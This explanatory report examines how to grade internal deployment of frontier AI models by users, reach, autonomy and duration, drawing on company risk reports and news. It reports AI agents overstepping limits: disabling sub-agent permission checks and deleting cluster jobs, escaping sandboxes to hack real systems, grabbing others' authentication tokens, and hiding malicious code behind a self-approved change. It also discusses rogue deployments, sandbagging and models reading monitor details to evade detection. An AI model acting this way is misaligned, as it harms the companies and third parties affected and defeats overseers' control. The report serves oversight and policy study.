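# Grading levels of internal access to frontier AI models

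## What internal deployment means and why access is graded

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) use them before offering them to anyone else. Staff use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment, which means making a model available for use inside the company that developed it. The company may release the same model to customers a few weeks later or not at all.

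Internal deployment ranges from research access to broad internal deployment. In research access, a small, named group uses a model to study or test the model itself. In broad internal deployment, many staff use the model for the company's ordinary work, or it has wide permissions in the company's systems. Most of the worry about internal deployment concerns the broad kind, but a company can move gradually from research access to broad deployment without any event that an outsider would notice. Grading access means placing a model's internal use on the scale between the two.

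### One model from training to release

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes the model's abilities and risks and covers most of its history.

Training began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of material. Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, so the new model was trained partly on the output of older ones. Further training, called post-training, then turned the text predictor into an assistant with the behaviour the company wanted. This process produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

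Anthropic saved versions of the model at various points in its development, known as checkpoints or, in Anthropic's vocabulary, "snapshots". It also kept a "helpful-only" version, which is useful for finding out what the model can do without safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used such a snapshot in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. A company may therefore have several variants of a model at once, with different people using each.

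Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours on an alignment review (a check for behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) before opening an early version to wide internal use. Anthropic said it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. This kind of check, which a model must pass before staff may use it widely, is called a pre-internal-deployment review. Mythos Preview passed, and staff got access to it on 24 February 2026.

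Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic publicly announced the model but did not make it generally available. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to a few partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Staff used an early version while development continued, but most of the evaluations in the system card describe the final snapshot, so they mostly don't cover the version staff first received. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes a similar account of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released several snapshots of that model for provisional internal use during late-stage training, and uptake grew over time. The line between internal and external access is also blurred,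 because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, for evaluation.

Release is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 system card* (2026) describes two configurations of a single, later model. Fable 5 is the one for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when a user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into another model, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public can therefore use the model, but not all of its capabilities.

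### Two definitions and two awkward cases

Most researchers define internal deployment by exclusivity. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but adds that the system must be in operation, performing tasks and producing value for the company. It counts work on a system that is still being built as development.

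Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's AI research, development or operating infrastructure. They list AI research itself, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. The definition deliberately covers models that customers can also use. They propose a separate name, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use.

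Delaney and colleagues give a third, wider definition. Their "internal use" covers every unreleased model, plus any public model that the company runs in-house with more capability, more access or weaker safety filters than customers get.

These definitions give different results in two cases. In the first, a publicly available model also writes the company's training code. In the second, only a few evaluators inside the company use the model, and nobody outside has access to it.

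| Definition | Public model that also writes training code | Unreleased model that only evaluators touch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stix and colleagues: exclusive to the developer | No, unless the in-house set-up counts as a separate system | Yes |
| Kwon and Casper: exclusive and in operation | No, with the same exception | Probably not; still in development |
| Delaney and colleagues: unreleased, or public with extras | Yes, because of the wider access | Yes |
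| Charnock and colleagues: does privileged tasks | Yes | No, unless the model itself does the evaluating |

A plain reading of exclusivity leaves out the public model, which seems wrong because that model is editing the code that will train its successor. A mistake or an act of sabotage there could carry over into the next model. Customers' use of the same model to draft emails doesn't reduce that danger. Charnock and colleagues cite a similar real case: OpenAI disclosed that its research team used Codex, a coding agent the company also offers to customers, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases.

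Defenders of exclusivity can reply that a public model connected to private tools is a different system, one that only the developer has. Stix and colleagues define the deployment of *systems*, and by a system they mean the weights together with things like prompts and retrieval databases. Kwon and Casper seem to rely on this reading, since their opening example is Claude Code, a public product, set up to reach Anthropic's private code. But this reading is too broad, because a public chatbot with a private prompt that answers staff questions about holiday leave would also be an internal deployment. The privileged-task test separates that chatbot from the Claude Code example without needing to settle what a "system" is.

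The privileged-task test is the one that works poorly for the evaluators' model. The list of privileged tasks includes "model evaluations", but it covers work that the model does, and a model under test is not doing the evaluating. If the same evaluators then ask it to write test questions or grade another model's answers, it becomes internally deployed, even though it has the same few users. Charnock and colleagues think such gaps are small, because models that only the developer has are very likely to end up doing privileged work. That is probably right over a few months, but it helps less in the first days, when a review like Anthropic's 24-hour one has to happen.

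The exclusivity definition covers the models that outsiders know least about. Charnock and colleagues accept that these models carry a danger of their own, because if nobody outside can assess an unreleased model, it is hard to judge how much harm a thief could do with it. The privileged-task definition covers the models on which a company's own research depends. It matters more for grading access because it focuses on what the model is doing, but a scheme that used it alone would miss a powerful model that only six testers can use.

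### Why a yes-or-no label fails

Under the exclusivity definition, both of these hypothetical companies have an internally deployed model. The first lets ten named testers question an unreleased model on machines with no network connection. The second gives a comparable model to three thousand employees and lets agents built on it (programs in which the model takes actions by itself) merge code and start training runs overnight.

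Defining internal deployment by privileged tasks does not solve the problem. The second company now has an internal deployment and the first does not, but a third company, where one researcher asks the model to tidy a data-processing script, gets the same label as the second.

Pistillo calls internal deployment an umbrella term for situations that differ in how exclusive the access is, what the model is for and how independently it works. Stix and colleagues distinguish three groups who might have access (the whole company, selected teams, or a few individuals such as the leadership) and three kinds of use (light professional help, support with portions of someone's work, and acting as a virtual worker). These give nine combinations, and deployments can also differ in which systems the model can change.

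A yes-or-no label also fails to track changes over time. For Mythos Preview, it would have changed on 24 February and then stayed the same, however many teams later adopted the model and whatever tools they connected to it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems change more continuously than public ones because no customers are demanding a stable version. Delaney and colleagues conclude that small additions, none worth reporting by itself, can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed.

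The label "internal deployment" still has advantages. It is easy to check and gives a law a clear trigger, whereas a grade encourages a company to argue for a lower one. But lawmakers have already written degrees into law. California's SB 53, for example, refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. A rule that depends on degree should specify what is being graded.

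Four criteria cover most of what the literature mentions:

- Users: how many people have the model and what their jobs are, with AI agents counted as users where they call on the model themselves.
- Reach: which code, computing power and production systems the model can get at, and whether it may only read them or also change and run them. Researchers call these resources the model's affordances.
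- Autonomy: how far the model acts alone. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose whether models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days.
- Duration: how long access has lasted. It was six weeks for Mythos Preview before the announcement, and six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, according to Stix and colleagues.

No published scheme sets numerical levels on all four, and the grouping only arranges other people's proposals. Duration is the most debatable of the four. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how long each internal deployment had been running, but decided this was a lower priority than asking about tasks, autonomy and monitoring.

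### The dangers a grade should track

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing just before launch suits products whose main danger is to the customer, but that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. The literature describes four dangers that a model can pose before release.

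Misuse by insiders means an employee or contractor uses the model to cause harm, such as through a large cyberattack, or tampers with later models. Theft means someone copies the weights and takes the model out of its developer's control. Loss of control means the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere. Concentration of power means a few people hold a capability that society does not know about and cannot check.

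Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months.

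These dangers do not all rise and fall together, which makes a single grade hard to build. Adding users gives more insiders the chance to misuse a model, so a short access list reduces that risk. But a short list may be the worst case for concentration of power. Stix and colleagues observe that when only the leadership or the board has a model, there is little or no meaningful oversight of what they do with it. A scale that gave a lower risk grade for fewer users would rate a model available only to the chief executive as the safest.

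Theft fits an access scale badly for a different reason. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, as METR notes, but the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist. Wider access presumably makes theft easier, but a model that only evaluators can use, or that nobody is using, is still worth stealing.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Until recently, one could treat internal access as a question about the short period before launch. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, suggests that this period may become indefinite. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release. The debates are partly about whether to keep future frontier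 models for internal deployment only, and partly about whether to train new ones at all.

The sources are anonymous, but there is some public evidence of the models' power and danger. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

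In 2025 Stix and colleagues predicted that companies might hold back their best systems for commercial reasons, because a model that automates AI research could be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. The employees in the Axios report reach the same conclusion out of fear. Whatever the motive, a model that is never launched misses the stage at which developers now do most of their testing and disclosure, and the only use left to consider is the company's own.

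Both companies responded to Mills. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Slower releases affect when the public gets a model, but don't determine what staff and agents do with it before then.

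## Number and roles of users

Stix and colleagues sort the users of an internally deployed model into three groups: the whole company, selected teams or projects, and a few individuals such as the leadership. They give no headcounts for these groups, and they had little evidence of which arrangement companies preferred. Developers often release a model to the public in stages, widening access as they learn from its users, but in 2025 Stix and colleagues could not tell whether any company did the same among its own staff.

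### Who the users can be

When a whole company has access, people with very different expertise use the model. They may include contractors, depending on their contracts and confidentiality agreements.

A company that limits a model to selected teams might choose them for their expertise, seniority or security clearance. It could pick the team that built the model, the engineers who add its safeguards, or technical staff and some non-technical colleagues. Stix and colleagues also include some outsiders: government partners, artists in an early-access programme, and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. This does not fit well with their definition of internal deployment as exclusive to the developer, but it matches what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

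Access can also be graded within the narrowest group. A company could show a new model to the chief executive, senior executives and board before telling the rest of the staff. It could also leave out the board, or give the model to the chief executive alone.

Stix and colleagues add AI systems as a fourth kind of user. A coding agent might pass parts of a job to copies of itself, or call a stronger model when it gets stuck. Other AI systems could even be a model's only users, with or without a person overseeing them.

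Two people on the same access list can also have very different power over the model. One may only be able to send it questions, while another can edit its system prompt, the standing text that precedes every request and steers the model's behaviour. An employee who can write anything there could tell the model to act in the employee's own interest. Stix and colleagues cite reports of a related case, in which the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point told the model to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Grok 3 was a public product, and outsiders would be far less likely to notice such an instruction in a model that only staff use.

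Some organisations also appear to let staff retrain a base model for their own purposes. Colleagues may then reuse these versions without checking them, and the company can lose track of how many exist. An access list that records only names therefore omits the important detail of whether each person can use the model, configure it or make new versions of it.

### What a headcount measures

Each extra user is one more person who might misuse the model, leak information about it or cause an accident with it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting serious misuse in a given year, and that users act independently. With *n* users, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*, which is 0.01% for ten testers, about 3% for three thousand employees and about 39% for fifty thousand people.

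On these assumptions, reducing the number of users from 3,000 to 300 cuts the risk roughly tenfold, which is the main reason to count users. But the assumptions are generous. Users differ; for example, a company can screen some of them carefully and know almost nothing about others. A hostile person may also take a job to get access to the model, in which case the risk depends on how easy it is to get hired. The formula also covers only attempts, not the damage each could do, which depends on the safeguards that apply to that user. Accidents probably depend more on the number and length of the model's runs than on the number of users.

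### Fifty thousand contractors

The case of Anthropic's contractors shows several of these problems at once. The company published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed there that roughly 50,000 people had used Claude models without the usual protection against biological weapons. They did so through its human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model or rate its answers. The missing protection was a set of blocking classifiers, programs that check a conversation and stop the model from helping anyone build such a weapon.

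The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. In that time the contractors generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. A cybersecurity blogger's reading of the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also describes an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts. In effect, Anthropic's systems treated contractors as insiders, although outside vendors chose them. Many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have been hired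 at one of them, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who worked on the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

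That is fairly reassuring, but the check was weakest for red-teaming, where the footnote suggests the danger was greatest. Red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so an attacker in that role would have been hard to spot. About 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, and the staff sample included 30 of them. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also said that finding the gap made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

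Whether these 50,000 people count as internal users depends on the definition. A headcount of employees would exclude them, as would a count of people with access to unreleased models if the contractors were working with models that customers could also use. The wide definition from Delaney and colleagues would include them because of the weaker filters. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

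A second incident involved people who were not on any access list for the model they used. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Until the outsider's tip, however, any count of Mythos Preview's users would have been wrong.

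A headcount limited to the company's payroll also leaves out outside testers, who may have the model in its least restricted form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes asking every organisation that tests the company's pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Anthropic did so because the incidents it was responding to had happened in other organisations' computing environments.

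### Agents and the people who start them

The number of users is a poor measure of how much work a model is doing. In one hypothetical company, three thousand employees each have one conversation with a model at a time. In another, twelve researchers each run a thousand agents. The second company has 0.4% as many human users but four times as many copies of the model at work. A ranking by headcount would class its use as research access, even though its deployment is larger when measured by activity.

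This gap could grow a great deal. Stix and colleagues describe a company that uses AI to go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. At that scale, an outsider could learn almost nothing about the risk of accidents from the number of employees with a login, but could still learn something about how many people could misuse the model on purpose.

Counting agents is harder than counting staff because agents start and stop within minutes, and one agent may start others. A company could report the largest number running at once, or total agent-hours in a month, and attribute each run to the person who set it off. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosure questions about who has access, but these concern employees and include neither measure. They ask separately what share of the company's inference compute goes to internally deployed models, which would give a rough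 idea of the volume.

Responsibility also becomes less clear as the number of agents grows, because an employee may not know which safeguards apply to every agent working on a task. Anthropic says it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intends. These controls matter more as each user starts more agents, since one wrong setting can then affect thousands of runs.

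### Why a small circle can be worse

A short access list limits misuse by ordinary staff, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that it could also help the few people on it seize power. They are concerned with future systems that surpass top human experts in the skills needed to do so, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, lists three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the most useful capabilities.

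Seizing power has always required other people. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, resign or warn others. A leader with enough capable and obedient AI systems would need far fewer of them. Exclusive access makes this worse, because nobody outside the group with access has a comparable system to detect or resist what the group is doing. Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within a leading project, and an access list can reveal only the second.

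Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They worry about a model that only the leadership can use and, to a lesser degree, about one that only selected teams can use. They think restricting access to selected teams can reduce misuse but may also limit oversight of what those teams do with the model.

Someone is also more likely to report abuse when more people can see how a company uses its model. If each of them had a 5% chance of reporting a serious abuse (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be 14% with three people, 40% with ten, and over 99% with a hundred. In practice, the chance would be lower for a small group, because leaders can choose people who are unlikely to object.

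This argument is about what could happen, and it depends heavily on what the model can do and what it is connected to. Ten evaluators on isolated machines are poorly placed to seize anything, while three executives directing thousands of agents on the company's main computing clusters are much better placed, even though fewer people have access.

### Separating users from observers

A company can let only a few people use a model while letting more people see how it is used. This keeps most of the safety of a short user list without the secrecy. More observers raise the chance that someone reports an abuse, and they add little to the risk of misuse if they can read records of the model's work but can't run it.

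The starting point is an individual account for each user. If the company also logs what the model does for each of them, an investigator can trace a run back to whoever started it. In the contractor case, Anthropic knew roughly how many people had access, but because logging was off, it had to reconstruct what they had done from raw transcripts.

Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on need and possibly security clearance. They also propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review. The most important limit for preventing misuse by a small group would be on the company's leaders. A chief executive who can use the model but can't secretly change its system prompt or turn off its logs is much less worrying than one who can do both.

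The weak point is that the leadership usually appoints the supervisors. Stix and colleagues therefore also propose sharing critical information with relevant government agencies. Independent reviewers offer another check, but so far they have often worked on the company's terms. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR assessment, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the assessment. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. They expect different terms in future, and evaluators who work inside a company for a time can see more than a document shows. Still, reviewers are a weak safeguard against a company's leaders if the company can suppress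 their findings.

Anthropic also has a governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports. It had not done so for the August report.

### What developers have published

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the approximate number of employees with access to each internally deployed model, how senior they are, and any tiers of access. Developers publish much vaguer information. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". In its statement about Codex, OpenAI named "the research team" as the user but did not give the team's size.

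The August Risk Report adds two unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plans to release the more capable one. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic does not expect wide deployment of the other, Model 1, even inside the company. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between narrow and broad internal use, but these descriptions again include no headcount, list of roles or access tiers for either model.

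Companies have some reason to be cautious, since a detailed list of who can reach an unreleased model would help a thief choose targets. For sensitive information in general, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish high-level summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. That would work here, because a range such as "100 to 500 employees, mostly researchers" would tell a thief very little. Anthropic has disclosed only one large figure, the 50,000 contractors, and only because a safeguard had failed.

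## Model access to code, compute and production systems

An access list shows who can use a model, but not which systems each person can connect it to. Two employees may each count as one user, even though one uses the model in a chat window with no access to other systems and the other runs it as an agent on the machines that train the company's next model.

### Three kinds of permission

Stix and colleagues sort a model's permissions into three kinds. Access permission lets a model read or use a resource, such as computing power, the company's code or documents about how the company oversees its models. Write permission lets it create new resources, mostly by writing code. Execute permission lets it act on other systems, for example by adding its code to the company's codebase without waiting for a person, updating a dataset, calling other agents, controlling robots or giving people instructions.

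They call this scheme "conceptually imprecise", and some of its entries are odd. Using compute counts as access, although a model can only do that by running something. Adding code to a shared codebase counts as execution, although most engineers would call it writing. It is simpler to ask, for each resource, whether the model may read, change or run it.

In 2025 Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of which resources models could reach inside companies, but they thought it plausible that future systems would have several at once. A model doing AI research needs computing power for experiments, tools to analyse the results and the internet to read new papers. If a company sets no limits in advance, a model might even hold all three permissions over its own weights and training, over the mechanisms that oversee it, or over those of its successors. Companies have a commercial reason to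 give a model more resources, since it can then do harder tasks, but this also makes it harder for its developers to oversee.

### What a model could do to four systems

Applying the three permissions to four kinds of system gives the following illustration, which is not part of any published scheme.

| System | Read | Change | Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code repository | Learn the company's methods; find passwords left in files | Add a bug or a hidden weakness | Run programs and start automatic steps, such as building a product |
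| Compute cluster | See other people's jobs, logs and results | Edit or delete jobs and data | Start experiments, training runs or more agents |
| Model weights | Copy the model | Alter how the model behaves | Answer prompts, which is ordinary use |
| Live production service | See customers' data | Weaken a filter or rewrite a system prompt | Launch a new version or shut the service down |

Nobody is likely to notice a model reading a code repository, because coding agents read code all day. Changes are easier to see, since the repository records each one and a person or an automated test usually checks it. But a backdoor, a weakness planted to be exploited later, is designed to pass those checks and may be discovered only when someone uses it. Anthropic already routinely gives models permission to change code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company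 said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases.

If a job disappears from a compute cluster, its owner will complain within hours. An extra job is harder to spot, particularly a small one on a large cluster, because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work and adds very little to a large bill. Altered training data could be even harder to trace, because the effect appears later, as odd behaviour in a different model.

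The usual ranking of permissions doesn't fit model weights. Reading code is fairly harmless compared with changing it, but anyone who can read the weight files can copy the model. Running the weights is routine, since every user does it with each prompt. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a cybersecurity blogger's account, mentions that Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, so an agent acting for only one of them should be unable to get it. If a model altered weights instead of copying them, the company could find out by testing the new version, if it knew that version existed.

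Customers quickly notice when a production service goes down, but a less visible change can last a long time, as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors did. No model caused that gap, but a model with permission to edit such settings could cause the same failure, and there is no obvious reason why anyone would notice it sooner.

Four of the eight routes to catastrophe that thezvi lists from Anthropic's August Risk Report match entries in the table. A model could plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of future models, copy its own weights out of the company, or set up a lasting rogue deployment on the company's machines. Knowing what a model can reach is less useful for assessing some of the other four. One is broad sandbagging on safety research, which means deliberately doing it badly, and a model needs no permission for that beyond being asked to do the research.

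A scale that runs from read to write to execute is a poor basis for grading access, because a company that reported only "read access" might mean that its model can search the staff handbook or that it can copy the weights.

### How internal versions differ from public ones

Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployments by how the company configures the system, how users access it, and what they use it for.

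Companies configure internal systems differently from public products because they control their own premises and know their users, so they can accept risks that they would not accept from anonymous customers. Public products have models trained to refuse harmful requests, content filters and limits on use. Internal systems can have fewer of these safeguards and more access than any customer gets. Kwon and Casper list read access to private code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems inside the company.

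A "helpful-only" model complies with any request, including harmful ones, and is the extreme case of reduced safeguards. Companies use such models in research because refusals interfere with the work. Stix and colleagues point out that if a company builds an internal tool on one, the tool's users get abilities that the public version does not offer.

Refusals and permissions protect against different things. Suppose a model can delete files on a cluster and an employee asks it to wipe a rival team's results. An ordinary model may well decline, but a helpful-only model would do it. If the company removes the permission, neither model can do it. Even without permissions, a helpful-only model can write dangerous instructions for its user. Refusals also do little to prevent accidents, because a model can delete the wrong files by mistake while carrying out a harmless request. A grade that records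 only permissions, or only whether the model refuses requests, would miss part of the risk.

The second difference is that customers reach a model through a fixed interface that measures and logs what they do, while some employees can change the system prompt, the model's behavioural guidelines and the tools it connects to. Kwon and Casper add that a badly written prompt can accidentally turn a system towards harmful ends. The ability to connect new tools matters most for grading, because one employee can use it to extend the model's reach without changing the model or the list of users.

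The third difference is in the stakes. A company might let a model analyse detailed records of its users' behaviour to make a product more engaging, or let it design experiments and write code for the next model. Kwon and Casper argue that when a system can call other AI systems, change code those systems depend on and start training runs, no single check (an input filter, an output review or a periodic audit) can capture the combined risk.

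### One employee on a sensitive cluster

Anthropic's August Risk Report describes an incident that shows how much a very small deployment can affect. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging nor automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to switch off permission checks for the sub-agents it started to handle parts of the task. One sub-agent then deleted a large number of jobs.

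Anthropic found out about the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

This deployment would have ranked close to the top of a scale based on the systems the model could reach, but at the very bottom of one based on headcount, because it had one human user.

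The incident also fits badly with Anthropic's main definition of the danger. Its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview describes a model that uses powerful affordances to exploit, manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. As thezvi points out, this definition leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes, and much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents was a side effect, including damage to the training pipeline. Permissions are useful here because they limit the damage a model can do, whether or not it is intentional.

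However, models can sometimes reach more than their company permits. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, models in internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. According to thezvi, Anthropic later reviewed its own tests and found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access. In three of them, the model hacked real websites.

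A list of permissions gives only the minimum that a model can reach. Its reach also includes whatever it can get at through mistakes and security flaws, and a model that is better at hacking will find more of those. Two models with identical permissions can therefore differ greatly in reach, and a company that moves its agents to a stronger model may extend their reach without changing any settings.

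### Reading the safety plans

Read access can be risky even though a model that only reads can't break anything directly. The clearest example is access to documents about the company's own safeguards. A model that was trying to avoid detection would benefit from knowing what its monitors check for and which activity they don't cover.

Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's coding agents can already reach select company systems and inspect material about the company's safeguards. Anthropic left certain weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models. It also redacted some text from the public version of its April report on Mythos Preview but let its technical employees read it. If those employees' agents can read whatever the employees can, they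 can read the redacted text too, unless Anthropic blocks them.

Blocking all such access would also cause problems. Agents can't maintain monitoring software without reading it, and some safety work depends on broad read access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and codebase so that the model could review the draft Risk Report. One concern in the review, which thezvi shares, is that a company that knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. A reviewer probably couldn't test the report's claims without this kind of access. A sensible compromise might be to let models read most documents but restrict access to details of how the company detects bad behaviour as tightly as permission to change its systems.

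### Changes that need approval

Many agents can propose a change but need someone else to accept it. How far this falls short of full write permission depends on how rigorous the approval is. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best practice was for a human engineer to review code written by AI, but they expected the volume of code to become too large for this. If approval becomes a formality, the agent can in effect change the system by itself.

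The approver also has to be independent of the agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In ten runs a model took action against real targets. In the most serious case, according to the blogger, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

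The attempt took place in an outside test, and a company's own codebase should be better defended than a public project. But it shows that a rule requiring "one approval" is too loose. Inside a company, the rule limits an agent only if the agent can't approve its own changes, whether by using a second account or by asking another agent.

### Borrowed accounts and chains of agents

The easiest way to give an agent permissions is to let it work through the account of whoever started it, so that it can do anything that person can do. The same model might then be able to change a production service for a senior engineer but not for a new recruit. A company that says "the model cannot change production systems" would be wrong if even one user's account allowed it.

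An agent may also gain access beyond its user's account. NDTV quotes an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 that describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during pilot use inside the company. An authentication token identifies the caller to a system, so an agent that finds someone else's token can act with that person's permissions. The report also mentions rare cases in which the model sent emails without authorisation to complete a task.

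The alternative is to give each agent its own account. OpenAI does this in Frontier, a product for business customers, in which every "AI coworker" has its own identity and explicit permissions. OpenAI's own staff may work differently. Separate accounts would make grading much easier, because the company could list what each agent may do and distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's in its logs. The drawback is that an agent with fewer permissions than its user will sometimes get stuck, which gives the user a reason to ask for broader permissions for it.

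Agents that call other agents complicate the count further. Write *P(a)* for the permissions that agent *a* holds itself, and *R(a)* for its total reach. Then

*R(a)* = *P(a)* ∪ *R(b₁)* ∪ *R(b₂)* ∪ …

where *b₁*, *b₂* and so on are the agents that *a* can call, and the symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined. Suppose one agent can only read code, but it can call a second that edits code, and the second can call a third that starts jobs on a cluster. The first agent then has all three powers, although its own settings say "read only".

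This illustrative formula gives an upper limit, because a called agent might refuse a request. That protection disappears if the called agent runs on a helpful-only model. A company could avoid the problem by never letting a called agent do more than its caller, in which case *R(a)* equals *P(a)* again. In Anthropic's cluster incident, by contrast, the sub-agents ran without permission checks.

### Where an upper limit might lie

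Companies have said more about what their models do than about what the models are allowed to do. Anthropic says its staff use its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, and that tests before deployment had not caught. The company paused access, then restored it in limited form with closer monitoring and more control for users. Neither statement specifies which systems the models could change.

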